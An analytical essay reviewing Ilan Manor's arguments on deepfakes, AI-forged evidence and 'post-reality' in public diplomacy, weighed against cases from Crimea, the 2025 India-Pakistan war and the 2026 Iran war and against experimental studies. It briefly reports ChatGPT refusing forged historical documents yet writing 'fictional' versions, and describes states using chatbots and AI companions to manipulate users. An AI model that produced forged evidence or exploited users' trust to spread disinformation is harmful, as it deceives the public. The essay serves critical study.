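# Ilan Manor on generative AI, disinformation and deepfakes as threats to public diplomacy

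## Public diplomacy and Manor's idea of post-reality

Public diplomacy is a government's effort to inform, influence and build relations with people in other countries. Ordinary diplomacy takes place between officials, while public diplomacy is aimed at voters, students, journalists and other members of the public. *Public Diplomacy in the Digital Age*, by Bjola, Cassidy and Manor, describes it as building bridges with foreign publics. Foreign ministries do most of this work, and during the 2010s they moved much of it onto social media.

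Ilan Manor, who teaches communication at Ben Gurion University of the Negev and belongs to a research group on digital diplomacy at Oxford, has studied that move since the middle of the decade. Manor and Huang (2022), in *Digitalization of public diplomacy*, set out his best-known idea, that digital technologies change diplomats' norms, values and working routines as well as their tools. Since 2023 he has written increasingly about generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images, audio or video on request.

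Manor is concerned with disinformation (false or misleading content spread on purpose), and in particular with deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that show a person or event falsely but believably. He argues that diplomats and publics will end up disputing whether events took place at all if any government can forge the evidence they rely on. He calls this condition post-reality. He was using the word almost six years before ChatGPT existed, and its meaning has shifted since.

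### From the meaning of events to the events themselves

According to Manor, foreign ministries went online partly to answer extremists. The US State Department wanted to explain American policy to Muslim internet users, expecting that people who could find a true account would stop believing the false one. The disputes that followed were mostly about how to interpret events. During the 2014 war in Gaza, the Israeli foreign ministry never denied that air strikes had killed Palestinian civilians, but argued that Hamas had used the civilians as human shields. Similarly, the Obama administration did not deny that the nuclear deal with Iran contained concessions, but ran a dedicated Twitter channel to persuade critics that no better deal was available.

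In *On Post-Reality Digital Diplomacy*, a January 2017 essay, Manor describes all this as a contest over narratives, which he says ended with the Crimean crisis of 2014. Russia's foreign ministry repeatedly denied that its troops had entered Ukraine. When the United States released satellite imagery of Russian troop movements, the Russian embassy in the United Arab Emirates replied with a tweet. Manor wrote that the two governments presented "not different narratives" but "different realities".

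By 2016 Manor saw the practice everywhere. Followers of the Russian foreign ministry saw an Aleppo free of terrorists, where residents were celebrating Christmas for the first time in years, while followers of the British foreign ministry saw a city that Syrian and Russian forces had reduced to rubble. After the attempted coup in Turkey that summer, many foreign ministries showed President Erdoğan making mass arrests of teachers, judges and civil servants, while Turkish accounts showed a parliament uniting and a country rid of its tradition of military takeovers.

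Aleppo and Turkey fit Manor's claim rather badly. Aleppo could lie in ruins and hold a Christmas party in the same week, and Turkey's government could arrest thousands of people while its parliament rallied. Each side could therefore choose what to show without inventing anything, as the Israeli ministry had already done over Gaza and the Obama administration over the Iran deal. Crimea is the only one of Manor's cases in which one government flatly denied a physical fact that another asserted.

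Governments and their alliances relied heavily on pictures in these disputes. NATO published satellite images to show that Russian troops had crossed into Ukraine, the British Foreign Office posted photographs of bombed Aleppo as evidence that the Assad regime was killing its own citizens, and the coalition fighting Islamic State circulated images of disillusioned fighters. In *The New 'New' Propoganda* [sic], Manor explains that ministries used pictures because people learn from infancy that images "carry the burden of reality". He gives the examples of families, who keep albums as archives, and the Auschwitz memorial, which holds vast numbers of photographs as proof of what happened there.

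His model of an image that settles an argument is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The Soviet Union denied that it had put nuclear missiles on the island, American diplomats showed photographs of them to the UN Security Council, and the two realities "collided into one", as Manor and Surowiec (2021), in *Public Diplomacy and the Politics of Uncertainty*, put it. (They call the pictures satellite images. American U-2 spy planes took them.)

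Compared with 1962, however, the Crimean case weakens a premise Manor later relies on. The Americans also had pictures in 2014, taken by satellite, but Russia kept up its denials. Authentic pictures had stopped settling public disputes between governments some years before anyone could generate a convincing fake from a text prompt. Manor seems partly aware of this problem, since his later essays put "prove" in quotation marks whenever they describe what ministries did with images.

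### One word, several causes

In 2017 Manor blamed post-reality on the way ministries behaved on social media. A few years later, in *Diplomatic Transparency and the Emergence of Post-Reality*, he blamed openness. The UN now streams Security Council debates and ambassadors live-tweet other meetings, so diplomats are nearly always on the record, where they can only repeat the national line. No American diplomat, for example, can say on camera that Crimea belongs to Russia. Manor argues that post-reality arises, even without forgery, because diplomats now rarely have the privacy in which they used to drop their public stories.

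Manor and his long-standing collaborator Corneliu Bjola gave the idea its academic treatment in "Public Diplomacy in the Age of 'Post-Reality'", a chapter in *Public Diplomacy and the Politics of Uncertainty* (2021), which Manor edited with Paweł Surowiec. In a review of the book, Zeli (2023) reads the chapter as a call for ministries to escalate their tactics and proactively counter an "assault on reality". He is unenthusiastic about it, and remarks that writers usually assume such assaults are a trademark of Russia and other non-Western states. He is more interested in the contributions of Lucy Birge and Precious Chatterje-Doody, who stress that Russia and the West each accuse the other of information warfare, and of Christopher Miles, who traces public diplomacy to rhetoric and, to some extent, to falsification.

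If governments have always mixed persuasion with untruth, as that criticism holds, it is hard to say when people had the shared reality that post-reality is supposed to have broken. Manor had conceded much of this himself in his 2017 essay, which opens with American examples of deceit: a president in the 1930s hid his wheelchair from the public, voters were misled over Vietnam, and the newspaper owners Pulitzer and Hearst fabricated news in the nineteenth century.

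In the essay that accompanied the 2021 volume, Manor and Surowiec attributed post-reality to yet another cause, propaganda that states tailor to individuals using data from digital platforms. Its aim, they write, is "to suggest that there is no reality". Their examples are "two Aleppos" and two Crimeas. For the Russian foreign ministry there is a Republic of Crimea with a flag, a parliament and borders, but most UN members do not recognise it. This dispute differs from the one over troops because whether a republic exists depends largely on who recognises it, while whether soldiers crossed a border does not. Two governments can therefore disagree about the republic without either being wrong about what a visitor would see.

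AI was at first marginal to Manor's idea of post-reality. In *The New 'New' Propoganda*, he calls the deepfake "the symptom not the disease". After generative AI arrived, he rebuilt the concept around it.

### Post-truth and post-reality

Oxford Dictionaries made "post-truth" its 2016 word of the year, for conditions in which objective facts sway public opinion less than emotion and personal belief do. Manor uses the term more narrowly, for the condition in which people hold rival accounts of the same events. Social media companies tailor what each user sees, so different users see different accounts. In post-reality, people dispute the events themselves, and each version comes with believable evidence.

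Manor draws the contrast in *Public Diplomacy in the Era of Post-Reality*, from February 2024, again using Crimea as the example. In 2014 armed individuals took over the peninsula. People derived several truths from that reality, including one in which the armed men were Russian and another in which they were not. Both sides took for granted that there were armed men.

Manor then imagines the same crisis with generative AI. In one version armed men have invaded Crimea, while in another Crimea is free and daily life goes on. The second version is supported by AI-generated images of Crimeans going about their business, videos of Volodymyr Zelenskyy assuring the world that nobody has invaded, and CIA satellite pictures that show no Russian forces. This is a thought experiment, since Zelenskyy became Ukraine's president only in 2019. Manor argues that tools governments once used to prove facts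 can now be used equally well to prove falsehoods, and he applies this to forged memos and battle plans as well as pictures.

Manor calls post-reality a "force multiplier", a military term for anything that makes a force more effective. He argues that each reality can support many truths, so a hundred realities can yield a thousand truths, and a million realities can yield ten million. This arithmetic assumes ten truths per reality. Manor gives no source for any of these numbers, which illustrate a mechanism rather than measure anything. They also leave out how many people see each account. Ten million accounts of an event do little harm if nearly everyone has heard only the same three, and a state that wants to mislead people may do better with one convincing forgery than with a million.

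### How well the distinction holds

In 2017, Manor described Crimea as the moment when governments stopped offering different narratives and began offering different realities, but in 2024 he used it to illustrate rival truths about a reality that was "one and the same".

The longer version of the 2024 essay, from Manor's blog and reposted by the website BIDD as *Diplomacy in the Age of Post-Reality*, partly reconciles it with the 2017 essay. Manor adds that even at the height of the crisis, Russian and American diplomats agreed in private that there were armed men in Crimea and argued only about who had sent them. *Quantum Mechanics and the Future of Public Diplomacy* (Strachan and Manor, 2025) goes further, reporting that a Russian diplomat could acknowledge that "some" Russian troops had crossed. Neither text names the diplomats. If the reports are right, the 2017 essay describes the two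 governments' public statements, while the 2024 essay describes what their officials accepted in private.

That does not quite make the distinction clear, because the answer also depends on how one describes the event. The two governments shared a reality if the event was "armed men seized Crimea", but not if it was "Russia invaded Crimea". Almost any dispute will move from one of Manor's categories to the other if someone describes the event a little more specifically. It seems better to treat post-truth and post-reality as the ends of a scale that measures how much the parties still agree on before the argument starts. On this view, Manor's claim is that AI pushes disputes towards the post-reality end, where the parties agree on almost nothing.

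Some of Manor's own writing suggests that post-reality is an old condition that AI has made easier to produce. Strachan and Manor say outright that AI has not changed the human propensity to misrepresent facts. It has reduced the labour involved. Removing Trotsky from photographs with Lenin took specialist editors, and building fake news sites took time and money, whereas generating a video takes little of either. In another blog essay, reposted by BIDD as *Real Fakes and The Future of Diplomacy*, Manor attributes "multiple realities" to social media, not AI.

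One reason to think the lower price matters more than it sounds is that AI-generated fakes can be harder to expose. Older disinformation often relied on real footage with a false caption, which a checker could disprove by finding and showing the original. Generative AI can make entirely new scenes, as The Jerusalem Post noted in 2026, and these have no original to find.

The other reason concerns genuine pictures. A photograph is good evidence of an event only if it would be unlikely to exist had the event not happened. Suppose an invasion would produce a convincing satellite image with probability 0.8, and that without an invasion forgers would produce an equally convincing one with probability 0.02. A viewer who began at even odds should end up about 98 percent sure of the invasion. If the forgers' figure rises to 0.4 because forging has become quick and nearly free, the same viewer should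 end up only about 67 percent sure. These numbers are invented, like Manor's millions, but they illustrate how cheap forgery can weaken an authentic picture as evidence. This does not apply to a viewer who knows that the picture came from NATO and trusts NATO, because that viewer has no reason to use the higher figure.

The phrase "many realities" is harder to defend. Manor states that truth derives from reality while "reality exists independently". If so, a forged satellite picture of an empty Crimea doesn't create another reality, because the soldiers are still there. Yet in the same essay he foresees a world "where there are no facts", and in the blog version he imagines people unable to agree that armed men exist or that Crimea exists. Strachan and Manor's comparison with the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which the physicist Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, has the same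 flaw, because Everett meant that the other worlds are real. Strictly speaking, Manor's realities are believable representations of one world, though there may be a great many of them.

The view is stronger as a claim about what people can find out. Hardly anyone who had an opinion about Crimea in 2014 had been there. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *We should talk about this more* argues more generally that photography has let billions of people share the outlines of one picture of the world, because it extends the senses beyond the here and now. On this reading, people in a post-truth argument disagree about how to interpret shared evidence, and post-reality begins when they no longer have any evidence in common. Each side then has its own photographs, videos and documents, and ordinary people have no practical way to tell which are real, so facts still exist but no longer help to settle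 public disputes.

Manor's idea of post-reality seems to apply much more to publics than to governments. In the blog version of the 2024 essay, he says that there will be no arbiter because nobody will be able to disprove a reality. His earlier remarks on deepfakes are more careful and probably closer to the truth. He wrote that militaries and leaders would disprove a fake video of President Putin announcing an invasion of the Baltic states within minutes, while average social media users might never learn whether it was real. Armies can check their own satellites and telephone one another, but the people whom public diplomacy tries to reach have only what somebody shows them. In these essays, Manor makes claims about how many of them a forgery would convince without measuring it.

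## Forged documents, images and video as evidence

Manor calls a forgery good enough to convince most people a "real fake". He takes the idea from *The Next Rembrandt*, a new portrait produced by a computer program. Microsoft data scientists and other AI specialists trained the program on 150 gigabytes of Rembrandt's work until it could reproduce his subjects, brushwork and way of painting eyes, noses and hands. In the essay on real fakes that BIDD reposted, Manor writes that Rembrandt obviously did not paint the portrait, but that it is not "not" a Rembrandt either, because it has everything that was distinctive about him. He finds the word "deepfake" misleading because it refers to deep learning, the technique behind the picture, when what matters is the effect on people's sense of what is real.

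The comparison explains how a forgery fools people, but it explains less well what makes something evidence. It makes some sense to call the new portrait partly real, because a picture can resemble a Rembrandt whoever made it. But a cable is evidence of an order only because a particular official wrote it, so even a perfect imitation of that official's style doesn't make a forged cable evidence. Museum curators consider more than style and also ask who has owned a painting since the seventeenth century. A journalist or an intelligence officer can ask much the same about a leaked document.

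Manor thinks forged text matters as much as deepfake video, which attracts most of the worry. He imagines forged memos and emails, battle plans in which Ukraine prepares to attack Russia with chemical weapons, and readouts of calls that leaders never made. In the Geneva Graduate Institute webinar *AI and the End of Diplomacy?*, he adds minutes of diplomatic meetings that never took place. In BIDD's *ChatGPT and the Future of Diplomacy*, he reported that in informal trials in early 2023, ChatGPT refused to write some false historical documents but would write "fictional" versions of them. He chose history because governments use the past to justify what they do now, as Russia does when it presents the invasion of Ukraine as a continuation of its fight against fascism. The trials covered only one early chatbot and did not show whether anyone would have believed the documents.

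AI probably changes less for text than for video, since memos were already easy to forge. On the night of 12 May 2025, two days after India and Pakistan ended a four-day war, the Hindu nationalist account The Jaipur Dialogues circulated a fabricated government letter purporting to confirm a radiation leak in Pakistan. Khan, Raj and Khan (2025) record in *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* that several large accounts posted near-identical versions of the story around midnight. They do not say whether anyone used AI to make the letter, though a forger would not have needed it.

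AI does help forgers of texts produce more of them. Manor fears that in a crisis chatbots could produce so much false material that diplomats could no longer sift it, and accurate information would disappear in the "noise". Fact-checkers already describe something similar. One says in the Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty* that he had examined about 70 separate false posts by the end of 7 May 2025, the first day of the India-Pakistan fighting, and that it felt like a month's worth within hours.

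### Why Manor thinks diplomacy would stall

Manor's essays contain the parts of a single argument. In order, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Negotiators need an agreed account of what has happened.
2. That account rests on evidence such as photographs, videos and documents.
3. AI lets almost anyone forge such evidence cheaply.
4. People attached to a false account distrust diplomats who contradict it, and reject compromise.
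5. Diplomats therefore cannot reach settlements, or cannot get their publics to accept them.

In the post-reality essay on BIDD, Manor concludes that AI may bring about the end of diplomacy. (Bjola and Manor used that phrase in 2024 for something else, AI systems dealing with one another.)

Negotiators may not need to agree on what has happened in a war. Strachan and Manor point out that Russia publicly calls Ukraine a Nazi state while Ukraine publicly demands its pre-2014 borders, and that no ceasefire would be possible if both kept to those positions in private. But they describe the "shared vision of reality" that negotiators must reach as the recognition that neither side can get what it wants by fighting. Two governments can share that judgement about the future while disagreeing about nearly everything that has happened so far.

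India and Pakistan seem to have done this. When they stopped fighting on 10 May 2025, Pakistan claimed to have shot down several Indian aircraft and denied losing any of its own. The two countries' accounts of the losses still conflicted months later, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Manor's premise holds better for agreements whose terms depend on the disputed fact. For example, a government that denies ever having troops in an area can hardly promise to withdraw them.

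### The Pakistani general's false confession

Strachan and Manor take their main example from the same war. On 8 May 2025 a video spread in which Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, the Pakistani military's chief spokesman, appeared to regret the loss of two JF-17 fighter jets. Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, traced the footage to a press conference of 27 December 2024, where the same journalists sat in the same order in the same clothes. Someone had put an AI-generated voice over the real footage. Alt News noticed faults in the lip movements, but Nighat Dad, who founded Pakistan's Digital Rights Foundation, called the lip sync "nearly perfect" in an interview carried by RNZ (2025). She said only the dialect and some typically Indian mispronunciations of Urdu gave the clip away.

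Nationalist influencers and at least one well-known journalist shared the video. News18 Bangla broadcast part of it. The Times of India, The Statesman and the Free Press Journal reported that Pakistan had admitted the losses, then removed or rewrote their stories. Strachan and Manor put the video's views at nearly a million. Sagar and Mahajan (2025), in *The Digital Frontier*, write that people shared it nearly 700,000 times on X, but they probably mean views. By comparison, Khan and colleagues found that an AI image of Rawalpindi's stadium in ruins, one of the most viral fakes of the war, had 9.6 million views and only 12,700 reposts.

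Fact-checkers exposed the clip quickly. The Pakistani newspaper The Express Tribune seems to have published its correction, *No, DG ISPR did not admit loss of JF-17 jets* (2025), the same day, and the investigative group Bellingcat published an account on 9 May. But a single day was a quarter of the war, which lends some support to Strachan and Manor's complaint that by the time a diplomat has established whether a video is fake, it is too late.

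Strachan and Manor suggest that Indians who believed the clip's claim that Pakistan had lost two jets might think they had the upper hand and resist de-escalation. They offer no polling to show that this happened, and the two governments stopped fighting two days after the video appeared. NewsMeter's *Pakistan's General admits to losing two JF-17 fighter jets?* reports that fact-checkers searched for an Indian government or army statement claiming the jets and found none, so officials don't appear to have relied on the forgery. Later fakes targeted the truce more directly. One showed President Trump appearing to accuse India of violating it with a drone attack, and had more than 344,000 views on Facebook when Full Fact's *Video of Donald Trump talking about India and Pakistan is a deepfake* (2025) was published.

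The general's clip was also not typical of what people saw. Khan and colleagues collected 1,200 posts and found that recycled footage was the most common form of falsehood on both sides. Accounts passed off footage of the bombing of Gaza as Indian strikes on Pakistan, and a plane crash in Philadelphia as an attack on Karachi's port. A clip from a flight simulator drew 2.2 million views, more than twice as many as the general's clip. AI has made convincing evidence easier to forge, as Manor says, but putting a new caption on an old video is even easier and is often enough to mislead people.

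Some of those who spread this material didn't much care whether it was true. The Jaipur Dialogues told its followers to amplify any news that damaged Pakistan, "true or false". ISD, a research institute in London, recorded that a self-described Pakistani journalist posted an old photograph of a crashed Indian jet and, when critics objected, said the image was "illustrative". Manor's argument assumes that people believe a false account because the evidence for it looks good. Here loyalty seems to have come first, and people that loyal will accept poor evidence.

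### Genuine pictures under suspicion

AI-made material was more prominent in the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel. Chopra (2026) reports in *What's real anymore?* that the news agency AFP had published more than 500 debunks by 1 April, and that between a fifth and a quarter of them involved AI. An AI video of Dubai's Burj Khalifa collapsing passed ten million views before X attached a correction. The Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* (2026) describes a post by the Tehran Times, a state-linked newspaper, with AI-made satellite images of a destroyed American radar in Qatar. The post drew almost a million views, and its images closely resembled the forged satellite pictures of an empty Crimea that Manor had imagined in 2024.

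The war also showed that people doubt authentic footage once they know fakes are common. After a real video seemed to show the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, with six fingers, rumours spread that an Iranian strike had killed or wounded him and that Israel was using an AI double. One post making this claim had nearly five million views. Forensic researchers explained that light on his palm had created the appearance of an extra finger. Netanyahu then filmed himself in a café, holding up both hands, but viewers objected that his cup stayed full after a large sip. After he appeared in another video with the American ambassador, they compared his ears with older pictures. One detection tool rated the café video as 96.9 percent AI-generated, while others classified it as real.

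In these conditions, someone can gain an advantage by dismissing authentic evidence as fake, which researchers call the liar's dividend. Here the advantage went to Israel's enemies. The Jerusalem Post reported that an Iranian-linked account accused Israel of faking the videos while using AI to make its own fakes. Israel's side had also contributed to the suspicion. According to Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts 'Proof of Life' Video* (2026), an Israeli-backed campaign had used AI videos to encourage Iranians to overthrow their government.

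More video of Netanyahu could not settle the matter for people who believed that Israel could generate unlimited amounts of it. This is a problem for public diplomacy, which reaches most people through screens. It was much less of a problem for other governments, whose officials could call or meet him.

Such doubts did more harm after an American strike on a school in Minab killed more than a hundred girls. Mahsa Alimardani of the human rights group WITNESS told the Reuters Institute that Iranian opposition media and diaspora accounts dismissed verified images of the casualties as AI-generated or recycled, on grounds such as "the lighting is too good". Investigators later confirmed the images were authentic. Meanwhile, an official Iranian account posted a photograph of a child's bloodstained backpack that AFP judged very likely to be AI-generated. The post gave people a reason to doubt the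 real photographs, which Iran had every reason to want them to believe.

Dismissing a real recording as fake doesn't always work, however. In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol blamed AI for a genuine leaked recording of him. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, classified 105 of the most-liked replies to Ardol's statement on X and found that 91.4 percent distrusted the statement and 1.9 percent accepted it. Many people thought the AI of the time could not have produced the recording's inside jokes and local slang, and others cited Ardol's reputation. Mohamed also studied replies to an AI-generated recording of Sudan's army chief. Of these, 82.1 percent distrusted the post, but only about a tenth of the reasons given concerned AI. Far more concerned the Israeli news presenter who had posted it.

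Popular replies on X are a poor sample of Sudanese opinion, and Mohamed warns against inferring beliefs from comments. Still, in both cases people seem to have judged the speaker more than the recording. If people generally do this, the liar's dividend should be largest for liars whose audience already likes them.

### Experiments on belief and trust

Laboratory evidence supports Manor more strongly. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments, the largest with 275 Americans. Participants watched a fictional local official, John Carter, apparently confess in a bar to taking a bribe. Some saw a real recording of an actor, others saw a deepfake with a different face, and a control group saw a version in which slot machine noise covered the confession. Before the video, some participants read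 a general warning that deepfakes exist. Others, including some who saw the real recording, read that this particular video was a deepfake.

The table gives the percentage in each group who thought Carter guilty and cited the video as a reason.

| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 86.5 | 62.5 | 47.1 |
| Real recording | 89.7 | 82.1 | 65.8 |
| Confession covered by noise | 10.4 | – | – |

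Without a warning, the deepfake was about as persuasive as the genuine recording. Nearly half of viewers still relied on it after being told it was fake. Some of them had not believed the warning, but 44.7 percent of those who accepted that the video was a deepfake still used it to conclude that Carter was guilty. The specific warning also reduced the genuine recording's effect by about a quarter, an experimental example of the liar's dividend. An experiment with 223 people in Britain, using a fully AI-generated video of a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat, gave similar results.

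The groups were small, between 34 and 48 people in the Carter experiment shown here. Clark and Lewandowsky also concede that participants may have treated the video as part of a story, in which Carter could be guilty even if the clip was fake. For Manor's purposes, it matters more that participants knew nothing else about Carter. Indians and Pakistanis have plenty of other information about each other's armies, and strong feelings about them, so a forged confession by a general would be only one of many influences on what they believe.

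Manor also expects fakes to reduce trust in the people who speak for institutions. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, tested something close to this with 17,199 readers of the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a respected German newspaper. Half took a quiz on telling AI-generated pictures from real ones and got 28 percent right on average. The other half had to say where pictures had been taken. The AI quiz raised readers' worry about misinformation by about 0.3 standard deviations and slightly lowered their trust in every news source, including the Süddeutsche itself. Trust fell by 0.05 standard deviations, or 0.1 in the paper's 2025 version.

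Yet the same readers' daily visits to the newspaper rose by 2.5 percent over the next three days relative to the other group, and after five months about a third fewer of them had cancelled their subscriptions. Campante and colleagues' explanation is that if every source becomes less reliable, the most trustworthy one becomes more valuable. A foreign ministry might benefit in the same way if its audience already considered it one of the better sources. But nearly all the readers in this experiment subscribed to the newspaper, and few ministries have an audience like that abroad.

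These results also bear on Manor's argument that a world of many realities makes people anxious, and that anxiety makes them want radical leaders who offer a simple world of friends and foes. He writes that such leaders then put their own nations first and undermine multilateral diplomacy. In *ChatGPT and the Threat to Diplomacy*, published by E-International Relations, he similarly describes estrangement and resentment leading to populists who abandon diplomatic forums.

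Manor cites no study showing that anxiety about what is real drives people to radical leaders, so this step in his argument is speculation for now. His examples, which include Islamic State, Trump's "America First" and Brexit, all predate generative AI, so at most they show that radical politics can grow out of some other kind of disorientation. The German readers also became more anxious about what was real, but they turned to an established newspaper. Their response is little evidence of how anyone votes, but it shows that people can react to this kind of anxiety in more than one way.

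### Private channels and institutions that vouch

Manor says that diplomats, like the publics they address, will lose the ability to tell what is real. One objection is that governments have intelligence services and can talk in private. Manor's own account of Crimea supports this objection, because in it Russian and American diplomats agreed in private about the armed men.

Forgeries can also be sent privately. In June 2025 someone set up an account on the messaging app Signal in the name of US Secretary of State Marco Rubio and used AI-generated text and voice messages to contact three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. In a cable obtained by CBS News, the State Department warned its posts that the impostor probably wanted access to information or accounts (*"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio*, 2025). One official told Lee that the attempts had failed and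 were "not very sophisticated" (*State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio*, 2025).

This attack differed from those Manor mostly describes. The impostor forged an identity to get something out of officials and, as far as anyone has reported, did not try to persuade them that an event had happened. A minister who doubts a voicemail can check it by calling the State Department, an option voters don't have when they doubt a video. But a better imitation, sent during a crisis to someone with no time to check, could do great damage without deceiving anyone in the public.

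Another reply is that forgery is old and that societies have never relied on a document's appearance alone. Wilde (2025), in *Pyrite or Panic?*, accepts that deepfakes have become easier to make and harder to recognise, but argues that institutions protect against them better than digital tools do. Sherman, Wilde and Patja (2025), in *Rethinking Deepfake Response with Gavin Wilde*, discuss the role of fakery over the centuries. Thomas Nowotny, an AI researcher at the University of Sussex, similarly suggested to AFP during the Iran war that people should treat photographs, video and audio like hearsay. Hearsay can still be valuable if the listener knows who is passing it on.

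That depends on people having someone to trust. A writer in Tech Policy Press objects that certificates of authenticity do little to convince people who distrust the issuer, and that the institutions that used to vouch for facts are losing credibility. Netanyahu's doubters discounted his videos because they came from the Israeli prime minister himself. In a dispute between hostile states, each public may trust only its own institutions, which may well be repeating the false account.

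Enli (2026), in *Authenticity in the Age of AI*, thinks the alarm about deepfakes is exaggerated. She argues that AI has more effect through the build-up of ordinary material, such as automated posts, synthetic comments and cheap mass-produced content, than through perfect fabrications. Her argument, which the recycled footage of May 2025 supports, counts against treating the real fake as the greatest threat. It counts much less against Manor's warning about noise, which is close to her own view.

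Diplomacy has not so far stalled in the way he predicted. Manara Magazine (2026) describes the Iran war as the point at which verification became just another claim that the public had no reason to believe, but Trump still announced a ceasefire on 7 April. Like the ceasefire between India and Pakistan, it needed the consent of only a few leaders, who had their own information and urgent military reasons to stop. Neither ceasefire tested whether a peace treaty that gives up territory could survive forged evidence. Such a treaty has to get through parliaments, elections and perhaps a referendum, and a public convinced by forgeries that its side was winning could block it.

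## Chatbots, AI companions and openly artificial images

Manor is also concerned with influence that doesn't rely on forged evidence. A chatbot can mislead someone who asks it about the news, an AI companion can gain a lonely person's trust, and a picture that nobody believes is real can still make a government look ridiculous or likeable.

### Chatbots as a source of news

In early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, Manor predicted that people would use it to follow world events, much as they used Twitter and Facebook. He argued in the USC Center on Public Diplomacy's *The AI Moves In* that wrong answers would leave users in "a false and alternate reality", perhaps one in which Syria is flourishing or Russia never fought Ukraine. His essay for E-International Relations adds the example of a reality in which George Soros engineered Covid-19. He does not report that ChatGPT produced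 any of these claims. The only actual fabrication he describes occurred when an academic asked ChatGPT to define "nation branding" and received accurate definitions with references to works that do not exist.

Manor got different results in his own trials, which he reported in a second post on ChatGPT for BIDD. The chatbot said Poland should pay reparations to Jews who lost property in the Holocaust, described Palestine as a "region" and a "homeland", and listed evidence that China violates human rights. It would not call Tony Blair or George W. Bush a war criminal. Manor suspected a Western bias in its answers.

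None of these answers contains an invented event. Whether Poland owes reparations is a moral and legal question, and there is plenty of evidence for what ChatGPT wrote about China. Manor complains that the answers undo the work of foreign ministries, since Poland's ministry presents the country as a victim of Nazi Germany and China's denies the abuses. But an accurate answer can undo that work as easily as a biased one. The contrast between the answers about China and the West is better evidence of bias, though a fair test would require asking the same question about each country.

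### Does a chatbot's nationality show?

By 2025 Manor claimed more broadly that American, European and Chinese chatbots promote the outlook of the places where companies develop them. He calls this a country-of-origin effect, after the marketing finding that a label such as "Made in Germany" changes people's willingness to buy. For BIDD's *AI’s Country of Origin Effect*, he asked ChatGPT, Copilot, the French model Mistral and the Chinese model DeepSeek why America was supporting Israel's war in Gaza. Then, in *AI’s Country-of-Origin Effect*, Manor (2025) asked ChatGPT, Mistral and DeepSeek why America supports Ukraine.

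The chatbots gave largely similar answers on Ukraine. ChatGPT's reasons ranged from Russia's challenge to the post-war order to the profits of American arms companies. Mistral called the invasion "brutal" and said more about Europe and NATO. DeepSeek wrote that America could weaken a rival without "risking a single American soldier in direct combat". Manor reads this as a Chinese view of American selfishness. He concludes that AIs are "an extension of state power".

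One question per war is weak evidence for that conclusion. Manor does not report repeating the questions, although chatbots word their answers differently each time, and he gives no rules for deciding which phrases count as national. In the Gaza trial, the two American chatbots differed from each other. Copilot called Hamas "militants", while ChatGPT used the word "terrorism" and wrote that Israel had "framed" the war as a response to the attacks of 7 October. Manor found the American models more critical of Israel than Mistral was, which hardly suggests they were promoting American policy.

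DeepSeek's answer on Ukraine fits Manor's argument less well. According to the longer version, BIDD's *How Different AIs Frame America's Support for Ukraine*, DeepSeek was the only one of the three to mention Russian atrocities, including the massacre at Bucha, and it accused Russia of "energy blackmail". Manor explains this by saying that Russia is China's ally but also a potential rival. By that reasoning, either praise or condemnation of Russia would seem to reflect a Chinese view.

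A larger test supports him on Chinese models. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, published by CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, examined how these models answer questions about other countries' politics, human rights and foreign affairs. On politically sensitive topics, Kimi switched to Chinese Communist Party messaging in about one answer in three and DeepSeek in about one in four. Some models stopped discussing the country altogether and gave China's official positions instead. The topic triggered these responses regardless of which country the question was about. The language of the question also mattered. Significant official framing appeared in 24 percent of answers in English and more than twice that share in another language.

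CEIAS attributes the pattern to China's rules on AI content. This cause is narrower than Manor's, because a government that censors its companies' models can produce the effect even if chatbots don't generally absorb a national outlook. Russia Matters also found bias in an informal comparison that included the Russian chatbot Alice, but concluded that at least some of the chatbots avoided crude propaganda even when it would have favoured their home country.

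In marketing, the country-of-origin effect depends on the buyer seeing the label. Telling people which country a chatbot comes from seems not to protect them from being persuaded by it. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, had 403 American adults debate a chatbot introduced as either American or Chinese. Both were GPT-4o, instructed to argue against the participant's view. People expected less goodwill and integrity from the "Chinese" chatbot beforehand, but it changed their minds about as much as the "American" one did. The topics were government surveillance and whether social media makes people stupid, so the study did not test a "Chinese" chatbot defending China, which Americans might resist more.

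Even if Manor is right about national slant in chatbots, the slant produces what he calls post-truth, not post-reality. The three chatbots' answers differed on America's motives but agreed that Russia had invaded Ukraine. An answer that denied the invasion would be closer to what he feared in 2023.

### AI companions

Some people treat a chatbot as a friend, partner or counsellor. Manor thinks these companions could influence people far more than an ordinary chatbot does. In *AI Companions and the Threat of Weaponized Synthetic Intimacy*, published in E-International Relations, he calls the closeness that a user comes to feel towards an artificial system "synthetic intimacy". A state weaponizes this intimacy by using it to deliver personal, sustained disinformation.

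Manor reasons that daily conversation creates attachment, and attachment brings trust. The user confides fears and troubles, so the companion holds a record of that person's weak points. Their conversations are private, so no journalist or official hears what the companion says about a war. If someone does find out and warns the user, the warning amounts to an attack on a relationship. Someone whose companion helped them through a divorce may refuse to believe that it works for a foreign government.

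There is good evidence for the attachment. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal workings so that some versions talked warmly and as if they wanted a relationship, while others were cold and formal. Compared with the cold versions, the warm ones raised people's sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and their sense that the AI understood them by 10 points. Willingness to disclose personal information rose by only 2.5 points, but it was high for every version, at 68 on average.

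Some of the results fit Manor's account less well. Moderate warmth produced the most attachment. People felt less understood as the month went on, and this decline was fastest with the warm versions, which they also did not find more helpful.

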